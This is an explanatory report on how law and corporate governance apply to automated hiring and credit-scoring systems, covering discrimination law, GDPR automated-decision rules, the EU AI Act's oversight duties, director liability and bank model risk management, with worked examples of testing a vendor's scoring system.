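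The harm in this case was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. The company has since begun to monitor its models in real time during training, and Kwon told the inquiry that this had let it report a later breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

The same delay would do more damage in recruitment, where the system would keep making decisions until the board learned of the problem. Suppose the vendor's June update caused the wrong rejections, the vendor discovered this in August, and it wrote to the company's general support address in September. If the board heard as late as the Australian prime minister did, the system would already have scored about 30,000 applications and wrongly rejected some 360 qualified people from the affected ethnic group.

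## What the law expects of the organisation and its leaders

If the hiring company's board learned of the faulty update three months late, the delay would be no defence against claims from the 360 or so qualified people the system had wrongly rejected. The laws that protect applicants mostly concern how a company's hiring process affects them. It rarely matters whether a recruiter or a vendor's software produced the result, or whether the directors knew.

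What directors knew matters much more when someone tries to hold them personally liable. A shareholder who sues them over poor oversight usually has to show that they acted in bad faith, so the directors could owe nothing even if the same events cost the company a great deal.

### Discrimination that nobody intended

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from using a hiring practice that disadvantages people of one race, sex or religion without good reason, even if nobody intended it. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Applicants who sue must identify the practice and show that it selects their group at a significantly lower rate. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicants still win if they show that the employer refuses to adopt a less harmful alternative that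 would serve the same purpose.

The system in the example recommends 45% of one ethnic group and 60% of everyone else, so the company would probably have to defend it. The vendor's 97% accuracy figure would help only a little, because it doesn't show the group's much higher error rate. The company would be in a weak position if it had turned down the vendor's offer of a version with a smaller gap. But nobody will think to ask for such a version unless someone has compared the groups.

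The company's intent affects what it pays under Title VII. Applicants can claim compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, but in a disparate-impact case they can still claim lost pay, and a court can order the company to change its process.

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue over disparate impact. The plaintiffs in the best-known case on AI hiring rely on this theory, as lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

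That case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used software from Workday, a large supplier of HR systems, and every employer rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that Judge Rita Lin let the case continue in July 2024, partly on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that she dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but kept the disparate impact claims.

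An agent acts on someone else's behalf, and an employer generally remains liable for what its agent does within the job it was given. So if Lin's theory holds, applicants will be able to sue the vendor as well as the employer, and the employer's own legal risk will not fall. The landlords in the RealPage cases were in a similar position.

On 22 June 2026, Lin largely rejected another attempt by Workday to end the case. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she allowed claims under California's discrimination law even where applicants and jobs were in other states. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools in California.

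In November 2026, Workday asked Lin not to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of potentially millions of applicants. In its filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". This defence ought to worry Workday's customers, because it implies that they made the decisions. Workday also argues that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features. An employer that has never looked at its settings would find it hard to explain them to a judge.

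Nobody has yet proved that Workday's tools discriminate, and the company denies it. Lin has provisionally allowed people to join a claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have. Workday also wants her to reverse that decision. She will hold a hearing in March on whether to certify the wider classes, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. An employer could face the same dispute if it kept no record of which applications the system had scored.

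### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders, unlike most employers, must tell applicants why they turned them down. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

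The official commentary on Regulation B describes one way for a lender to identify its reasons for rejecting an applicant. The lender works out the average points on each factor for applicants who only just passed, then finds the factors on which the rejected applicant fell furthest below those averages.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
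| Missed payments | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Credit already in use | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| Years at current address | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Income | 30 | 32 | 2 |

The lender would have to tell this applicant that missed payments were the main reason for the refusal. If she has never missed one, she knows that something is wrong and can object. A job applicant who hears only that the company has decided not to proceed cannot spot or challenge a mistake like this.

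This method works because the scorecard adds up points. With a more complex model, the lender can only estimate how much each factor contributed. Regulation B has no exception for models that are hard to interpret, so a lender that can't identify the real reasons for a refusal can't lawfully rely on the model to refuse people, however accurate it is.

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job application can have such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a specific law or based on the person's explicit consent.

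A December 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice makes it much harder for the hiring company to defend itself by saying that a recruiter sees every result and can overrule it. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which had supplied a poor score for someone whom a bank then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost every case where the score was insufficient.

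The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation it didn't have, while the agency that had the explanation would not have to give it to her.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude from this judgment that a company can meet every oversight requirement in the EU's AI law and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. They point out that the court looked at the whole process of granting a loan, not just at whether a person had formal authority to decide.

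This makes an override rate of 1% awkward for the hiring company, because a regulator could take it as a sign that recruiters merely pass on the system's results. The company could reply that recruiters read every application and the system is usually right, but it would need evidence other than the rate. The company would normally remain responsible, because when a vendor scores applicants only on a customer's instructions, the customer is usually in charge of the data and answerable for its use. SCHUFA, by contrast, ran its scoring for its own purposes.

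Article 22 doesn't require the company to read all 10,000 applications. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications, for whom a fully automated first sift may be necessary. Applicants would still have the right to have a person review the decision, to give their side and to contest it. Under the same guidelines, a token review doesn't count, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

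Applicants may also be able to find out how the system reached its result. A phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. If a company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's right to an explanation. Trade secrecy therefore gives companies in the EU much less protection than many vendors' contracts suggest.

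### California's rule on dismissals

In September 2026, California passed a law covering current employees. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The statute (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026) also requires the employer to tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a person reviewed the decision.

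The law doesn't cover hiring. A wider bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered almost all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom considered the bill's restrictions too broad and noted that forthcoming privacy regulations would deal with part of the problem.

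Those privacy regulations do cover hiring. From January 2027, larger businesses in California that let technology replace or substantially replace human judgment in hiring must notify applicants and give them certain rights. A business can avoid these duties if a person is involved in the decision, but that person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who accepts the output after ten seconds would probably not meet these requirements.

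The new statute is looser about what the reviewer must do. It lets her corroborate a dismissal with "data that was collected or used to produce" the system's output. Suppose a warehouse's system recommends dismissing a worker for absences that a faulty badge reader recorded in error. A reviewer who checks the badge records will find the same absences and confirm them. The statute also accepts supervisors' evaluations as evidence, but it doesn't require her to ask the worker's supervisor. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* also notes that the law leaves "primarily relies" undefined.

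The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes two hours at $40 an hour, it costs $80, so an employer that cared only about the penalty would save money by skipping the review unless the chance of having to pay was above 16%. The employer could owe more than the penalty, because the authorities can also seek punitive damages and legal costs. An earlier version of the bill would have let workers sue for damages themselves, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show, but the final text gives enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

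The burden of proof may matter more than the penalty. Once someone has shown that the employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. This is very hard to prove without a record of who reviewed the decision and what they looked at.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates how companies build and supervise systems it classifies as high-risk, whether or not a particular decision turns out badly. These include systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act divides the work of human oversight between the provider and the deployer.

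Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Article 14 prescribes a procedure for only one use, identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. In that case, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

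Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the hiring company, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, tell applicants that it uses the system, and suspend the system if there is reason to think it poses a serious risk. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

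The high-risk duties do not bind the company yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts. The GDPR and discrimination law apply in the meantime. A company that found in 2026 that its recruiters approve everything the system recommends could already have a problem under Article 22 of the GDPR.

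### Does requiring oversight help?

Legal scholars disagree about whether duties like these protect people. Laux and Ruschemeier object that Article 14 places the duty on the wrong party and possibly requires the wrong remedy. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but research also links automation bias to workload, time and accountability, which the deployer controls. For example, a provider can do little to stop a head of recruitment from giving each recruiter 500 applications a month.

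Article 14 also requires only that reviewers be able to remain *aware* of the bias. A provider could read this as a duty to put a warning in the manual, but experiments give little reason to think a warning would help much. Skitka's students made omission errors even though they knew the aid could fail, and doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because the article requires oversight to be effective, courts should not accept a warning that changes nobody's behavior. They would read the deployer's duty to train and support reviewers the same way. Their interpretation is plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

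Such a duty would be difficult to enforce. One wrong decision can't show that a reviewer was biased, because careful people also make mistakes, and re-running the process as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the records, including time stamps. If a recruiter approved 60 rejections in ten minutes, an expert could point out that she spent an average of ten seconds on each. That would be good evidence of poor oversight, though it wouldn't prove that any particular rejection was wrong.

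Sometimes people can't agree on what a correct result would be. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a system that invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. Women's selection rate is 75% of men's, below the provider's own four-fifths threshold. A reviewer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies less on fixed statistical thresholds than on context. If she lets the result stand, it is unclear whether she has deferred too much to the system or exercised the judgment the Act calls for.

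A provider anxious to comply might also go too far and attach a note of doubt to every result, leading reviewers to overrule more of them, including correct ones. Those mistakes would harm the deployer and the people affected, not the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including their tendency to reject good advice. Companies would then have to keep up with the evidence instead of fixing one bias from a list.

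In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably do what most of them require. He argues that such policies also do harm by making it easier to adopt systems that shouldn't be in use. An agency can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and when something goes wrong, the official takes the blame for a failure she had little chance of preventing. Workday says that its customers keep full control of hiring and that its tools have "human oversight at their core". It would be easy to read this as shifting blame in the same way, though whether the statement is true depends on how those customers actually work.

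Green wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives could then approve or reject the plan. Under the same rule, before the system handled real applicants, the hiring company would have to test whether recruiters catch wrong scores.

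More recent work supports his concern about appearances. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns that oversight can become "procedural theater". In his own research, systems designed to give quick, direct answers led people to rely on them more over time and then to miss even obvious errors. If this holds outside his experiments, an agency could pass a review of its oversight in the first month and fail the same review a year later without changing anything.

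The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) accepts much of the criticism. It rejects the assumption that a human reviewer can make up for a defective system, and warns that organisations may skimp on testing because they expect reviewers to catch the errors. But it treats these as failures of implementation that organisations can address. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so a company can't treat it as a guide to compliance.

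The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). Reviewers need a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit their role. The last two are the hardest to meet. In Poland, advisers at job centres could officially change how an algorithm had classified unemployed people, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited such changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An inspector who looked only at the software would have seen an override function and found nothing wrong.

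The EDPS cites experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. They were no more likely to follow a system designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This is a problem for any law that relies on reviewers to protect applicants, because even a well-trained recruiter with enough time may not intend to do so. The findings also suggest that an employer has to tell its reviewers that fairness is part of the job, and accept slower decisions as a result.

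The EDPS and Green disagree less than they seem to, since both think that an organisation should have to justify using a system and that evidence should determine how people oversee it. They differ on what to do when such evidence is lacking. The EDPS recommends better conditions for reviewers and regular external audits, whereas Green would not let an agency adopt the system. His position is more convincing for a new system that makes serious decisions about people, because the agency can still wait for evidence. It is harder to apply when the system would replace poor human decisions, because those decisions would continue to harm people if the agency rejected it.

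The legal requirements are also worth keeping, even if reviewers catch few errors, because they let a rejected applicant demand that a named person reconsider her case, which she couldn't do with a fully automated process. She may be able to provide information the reviewer didn't have, such as a qualification the system missed. But this helps only applicants who know about the decision and contest it, and many never do.

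### What directors have to know

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts have defined the oversight that directors owe shareholders. The main case is *Caremark* (1996), about a healthcare company that had paid large penalties over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen held that directors can be personally liable if they fail to make a good-faith attempt to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them. He also called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

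In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that shareholders can bring such a claim if the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or if they had one but consciously failed to monitor it, typically by ignoring clear warnings ("red flags") that the company was breaking the law. In either case, the directors must have known that they weren't doing their job, so even gross negligence isn't enough.

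The clearest example of a missing reporting system is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure for managers to report problems. Managers had received several warnings, but the minutes showed no sign that the board had heard about them. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that managers kept the board informed about operations generally. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was central to the company's business and it considered these measures insufficient.

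The Boeing case shows how directors can fail on both counts. In 2021, a Delaware court let shareholders sue over the two crashes of the 737 MAX. They alleged that the board had no regular process for monitoring aircraft safety and that, after the first crash, it treated the accident mainly as a public relations problem. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle.

Directors almost never lose a judgment on a *Caremark* claim, because courts dismiss most of these claims before trial and those that survive generally settle. One of the few to reach trial, over Facebook's handling of users' data, settled on the second day in July 2025. No Delaware court appears to have held directors liable for failing to oversee an AI system.

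The nearest comparison may be a shareholder case about SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers used in 2020 to reach its customers. Its board had apparently not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years, but the court dismissed the claim in 2022. Two committees were nominally responsible for cybersecurity, and a poor reporting system isn't the same as a bad-faith failure to have one. The shareholders also hadn't shown that the company broke a law rather than took a business risk. An AI system that makes bad commercial forecasts would probably also count as a business risk, but one that discriminates illegally would not.

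By this standard, the hiring company's directors would probably not be liable. Their quarterly report is a kind of reporting system, even though it does not show the 120 people who were wrongly rejected. A court might also find that recruitment software is less central to most companies than food safety was to Blue Bell. The directors of a recruitment agency that sells the system's results to clients would have more reason to worry.

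The directors' position would change if the head of recruitment sent them the selection rates of 45% and 60% with a lawyer's warning, and they left the system running for another year. Directors who think only of their own liability might therefore prefer not to receive the comparison. *Marchand* limits this avoidance, because deliberately arranging to hear nothing about a central legal risk can itself be bad faith. *Caremark* puts little pressure on a board to ask for better figures about less central risks.

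In a case against McDonald's in January 2023, a Delaware court held for the first time that corporate officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own area, which includes reporting red flags upwards. The officer was the company's global head of human resources, and the alleged red flags concerned sexual harassment. The court dismissed the claims against the directors that March. An executive responsible for recruitment could be liable for breaching the same duty if she knew the system was rejecting one group unfairly and kept it from the board, although a plaintiff would still have to show bad faith.

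### Named managers in British finance

UK financial regulators can use a lower standard. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in that area, the regulator can act against the manager personally. It must show that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take, but it doesn't have to show bad faith.

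Buying a system doesn't satisfy that duty. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready, and the regulator found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure the bank tested them properly. The case didn't involve AI, but a manager who repeats a vendor's accuracy figure to the board without asking how the vendor obtained it is taking a similar risk.

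The regime makes it harder for departments to lose track of who is responsible, since a regulator can look up who was in charge. It doesn't cover ordinary employers, so it would apply to the head of recruitment in the example only if she held a senior management function at a financial firm. Banks are also subject to supervisory guidance on how to check their models. In July 2025, the UK government and regulators began consulting on ways to cut the regime's paperwork.

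The table lists the duties and the records that would help show compliance. The law requires some of these records, and a court or regulator would be likely to ask for the others.

| Duty | Who bears it | Evidence of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid unjustified disparate impact (Title VII) | The employer, and possibly the vendor as its agent | Selection rates by group, evidence that scores relate to the job, alternatives considered |
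| Give reasons for refusing credit (Regulation B) | The lender | Specific reasons for each refusal, traceable to factors the model used |
| Restrict solely automated decisions (GDPR Article 22) | The organisation in charge of the data, which can include a scoring agency | Records showing that reviewers use other information and change results, and a working way to contest decisions |
| Corroborate dismissals and discipline (California, from 1 July 2027) | The employer | Who reviewed the decision, what they examined, and a copy of the notice |
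| Design for effective oversight (AI Act Article 14, from 2 December 2027 for recruitment) | The provider | Instructions, override controls, and tests of whether reviewers use them well |
| Assign and support oversight (AI Act Article 26, same date) | The deployer | Reviewers' training and authority, monitoring results, at least six months of logs |
| Oversee legal compliance (*Caremark*) | Directors, and officers within their area | Minutes, regular reports on the main legal risks, and what the board did about warnings |
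| Take reasonable steps (UK senior managers regime) | The named senior manager at a financial firm | The statement of responsibilities, questions put to suppliers, and checks on their answers |

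## Checking a system without being able to read it

Managers at large banks have to rely on models that predict which borrowers will repay, but few can follow the mathematics. Banks therefore developed model risk management, a routine for finding out how far they can trust a model and deciding what to do when it fails. Managers don't have to understand the model themselves, but they need qualified people to test it and have to act on the results.

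US regulators set out this routine in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 they replaced it with a shorter and looser version, SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). Both versions cover roughly the same steps, and a company that scores job applications could follow them too.

### From inventory to audit

An organisation can't check a system it doesn't know it has, so the routine starts with an inventory. The hiring company's entry for its scoring system might list the person responsible, the vendor, the current version, the jobs it may be used for, the latest test results and what recruiters should do if someone switches it off.

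Systems missing from the inventory are harder to deal with. A recruiter might use her own chatbot account to summarize applications, or a vendor might add an AI feature to software the company already uses. An opinion column, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), points out that a bank with a policy against unapproved tools also needs evidence that staff follow it. The law firm Polsinelli advises banks to list AI features inside other companies' products as well, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* (2026).

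Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many tools are still missing, in the same way that biologists estimate fish populations. Suppose an anonymous staff survey finds 12 AI tools and the company's network records show 10, six of which the survey also found. The survey therefore probably found about 60% of all tools, which suggests a total of about 20, or four more than the 16 found by the two searches together. The true number could be higher, because people who hide a tool from the survey may also use it on their own phones, where the network records would miss it.

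The organisation then ranks its systems by materiality so that it can focus on the most important ones. In the 2026 guidance, materiality is based on a model's exposure (how much business depends on its output) and its purpose. A system that scores 10,000 applicants a month would rank far above one that corrects spelling in job adverts.

Ranking systems by risk can go wrong if the ranking counts only the organisation's own losses. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", but wrongly rejecting an applicant may cost a company nothing that shows up in its accounts. The Federal Reserve's definition of a model also leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's unlawful averaging of earnings.

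A system can also look less risky when a person appears to review its output. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published a framework for examiners assessing generative and agentic AI. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the framework's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. But if underwriters accept almost everything the system recommends, it gets less scrutiny because of human review that doesn't work.

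Validation comes next, normally before anyone uses the system. Qualified people test whether it works for its intended use and where it fails. They look at how the developers designed it, compare its outputs with what actually happened, and decide what to monitor later. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the guidance suggests limiting its use or watching it more closely. The intended use matters because a system that works well for one purpose can do harm when used for another. For example, scores that work well for sales jobs may be useless for engineers.

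Validation achieves little if nobody acts on it, so the guidance also calls for effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. At the hiring company, the head of recruitment chose the system and may not want to hear that it was a mistake. A junior analyst has no stake in that choice, but she might not have the authority to get a serious fault fixed.

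In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase's specialist model reviewers approved a seriously flawed model. The bank's investment office was exceeding a limit on how much it could expect to lose in a day, and the new model roughly halved the estimate. Staff ran it partly by copying data between spreadsheets, one of which divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The bank's own inquiry found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure from the office and may have been more willing to overlook problems. The office went on to lose about $6.2 billion. The model made its positions look safer than they were, though it didn't cause all of the loss.

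A system that passes validation can get worse later, because the vendor updates it or different people start to apply. Ongoing monitoring can catch this if it tracks the right figures. After the vendor's faulty update, for example, the system would recommend 58.6% of all applicants, up from 58.5%, but only 37% of applicants from the ethnic group, down from 45%. With 1,000 applicants from the group each month, a drop that large would very rarely happen by chance, so a monthly chart of recommendation rates by group would show the problem within weeks.

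Internal audit then checks whether all this happens. The auditors generally don't repeat the validation. They might pick ten systems from the inventory, ask for the test reports and find out whether anyone fixed the faults. They could also pick ten tools that staff are using and see whether the inventory lists them. Such an audit can find skipped steps, but a company can complete every step and still run a bad system if the tests were poor.

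### What tests from outside can find

The hiring company can't inspect the scoring system's code, but it can submit applications and see the scores it returns. It can learn a lot this way, although each kind of test misses some problems.

The most direct test the company could run is to check whether employees with high scores turned out to be good at their jobs. This takes months and covers only the people the company hired, so it can't identify any of the 300 qualified people whom the system wrongly rejected. If nearly all of those hired scored between 70 and 95, the score may also look less useful than it is, because the test leaves out the weak applicants whom the system correctly rejected.

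To find those people, the company has to look at rejected applications. It could ask experts to judge a random sample without seeing the scores, which might otherwise influence them. A sample of 200 from all 4,150 rejections would contain only about 27 applications from the ethnic group, too few for a reliable comparison. If the company instead drew 200 from the group and 200 from everyone else, it would find that about 22% of the group's rejections were wrong, give or take six points, compared with about 5% of the others, give or take three. Reviewing the 400 applications at six minutes each would take 40 hours and cost $1,600. Experts can make mistakes too, so the test measures the system's agreement with good human judgment. Interviewing some of the rejected applicants would be a stronger test but would cost more.

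A second test, benchmarking, compares the system with a simpler model. The company could write a checklist that gives points for the required qualifications and relevant experience, and apply it to the same 10,000 applications. If the checklist predicts which applicants will be good employees about as well as the system does, the company may not need the opaque system.

Reviewers can also use disagreements between the two models to choose which applications to read. Suppose the checklist disagrees with the system on 800 applications, including 120 of the 300 wrong rejections. Reading those 800 would cost $3,200, or about $27 for each wrong rejection if the reviewers recognised them all. Reading all 10,000 to find all 300 would cost about $133 for each wrong rejection. But reviewers who read only the disagreements would miss the other 180, because the checklist rejected those people too. This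 is most likely to happen when both models copy the same past decisions, such as routinely turning down people with career breaks.

The company can also change one input at a time. It could submit the same application twice, once with a two-year career break and once without, and see whether the score changes. This works well for simple effects but can miss combinations. Suppose the system calculates

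$$\text{score} = 70 - 15gp$$

where $g$ is 1 for an applicant with a career break and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is 1 for an applicant who has worked part-time and 0 otherwise. If the testers use only applications from full-time workers, $p$ is always 0 and the career break seems to make no difference. For someone who has worked part-time, it costs 15 points. With 20 such characteristics there are only 20 single changes to try, but 190 pairs.

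A test that changes only the applicant's name can also miss discrimination, because the system may ignore names but mark down a postcode or school that is common in one ethnic group. Changing the postcode as well might reveal this, but only if the tester thinks to do it.

These tests take more work if the vendor's system is built on a large language model, because the same application may get a different score each time. Suppose repeated scores have a standard deviation of about six points and a career break lowers the average score by two points. The company would need to submit each version about 140 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that the OCC thinks conventional validation may be insufficient for systems with such unpredictable outputs. The OCC encourages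 tests that include misleading inputs and check whether similar prompts get different responses.

Tests by group, such as the four-fifths rule, are unreliable when a group is small. If the system recommends 60% of applicants from other groups, a 12-point shortfall in a group with only 30 applicants a month could easily be chance in one month's results. The same shortfall would be clear over a year, with 360 applicants, but by then the vendor may have changed the system several times. Comparing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The company should therefore repeat the test on new applications before drawing conclusions from a worrying result, though it might reasonably suspend the system in the meantime if the difference is large.

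A system can pass many tests and still have rare faults. If 300 randomly chosen test cases show no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 1%, or 100 applications a month. The company also has to measure separately whether recruiters would notice the errors, because none of these tests measures that.

### What to put in the vendor's contract

SR 26-2 acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but still expects banks to validate what they buy. The 2011 guidance was more specific, and suggested that a bank rely more on benchmarking and on changing the inputs when it can't see the code. A vendor can make even these tests impossible, for example by prohibiting test applications or by changing the system without notice. The buyer has the most influence before it signs, so it should settle test access and notice of changes in the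 contract.

Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the November framework, recommends boundaries that a bank can test. "The system supports fair hiring" is too vague to test. "The system may score applications for sales jobs but may not reject anyone without a recruiter's approval" is much better. The hiring company's contract should also secure:

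- **Evidence.** The vendor describes the applicants and jobs behind its 97% accuracy figure, explains how it decided which results were correct, and gives error rates by group.
- **Test access.** The company may submit invented and altered applications to the same version that scores real people, as often as it needs to.
- **Notice of changes.** The vendor announces material changes early enough for the company to repeat its tests, and labels each score with the version that produced it.
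- **Records.** The company can export every application, score and version number, including after the contract ends.
- **Incidents.** The vendor reports serious faults to a named person within a fixed time and helps to investigate them.
- **Independent inspection.** If the vendor won't show its code to the company, it lets an outside expert examine it in confidence.
- **Liability and exit.** The contract states who pays for errors and lets the company suspend the system without a penalty.

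It is important for a company to be told when a vendor changes a system. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that a single validation may not be enough when the vendor can alter the system's behaviour by updating the model or its prompts. A company that tested the scoring system in May would know little about a new version released in June.

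Liability clauses often protect the buyer less than it expects. The American Banker column reports that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. If the hiring company paid $60,000 a year, that cap would equal about $167 for each of the 360 people the faulty update wrongly rejected. The company would probably have to pay any compensation above that itself.

A small buyer may not be able to get all these terms from a large vendor. It could still run its own sample of past applications through the system before buying, and use the system for fewer decisions if the vendor refuses further tests. If the vendor won't allow any testing, the buyer would have to accept the legal risk on trust, and would do better to look for another vendor.

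### What US regulators changed in 2026

The 2026 guidance keeps the main steps but gives banks much more freedom in how they carry them out. The table compares it with the 2011 version, drawing partly on *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Orrick.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | Banks of all sizes in principle, with effort scaled to their use of models | Most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
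| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods; excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Review | At least once a year for each model | As often as the model's risk and use warrant |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Quality depends on rigour, not on organisational structure |
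| Overrides | Analysis of how often staff overrule a model and whether this improves results | Not discussed |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Status | Guidance, but examiners often treated it as binding | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

Orrick gives the earlier size threshold as $1 billion. That figure dates from 2017, when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the earlier guidance for the banks it supervises. The new guidance may still be relevant to a bank below $30 billion if the bank relies heavily on complex models.

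The statement that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism" probably has the greatest practical effect. Under a footnote, regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner therefore can't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance on inventories, but could act if the bank's ignorance of its own models endangered it. A bank whose model discriminates against borrowers also remains liable under lending law.

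Examiners may find these remaining powers harder to use in practice. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap other recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks. She was concerned that the policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI-related risks.

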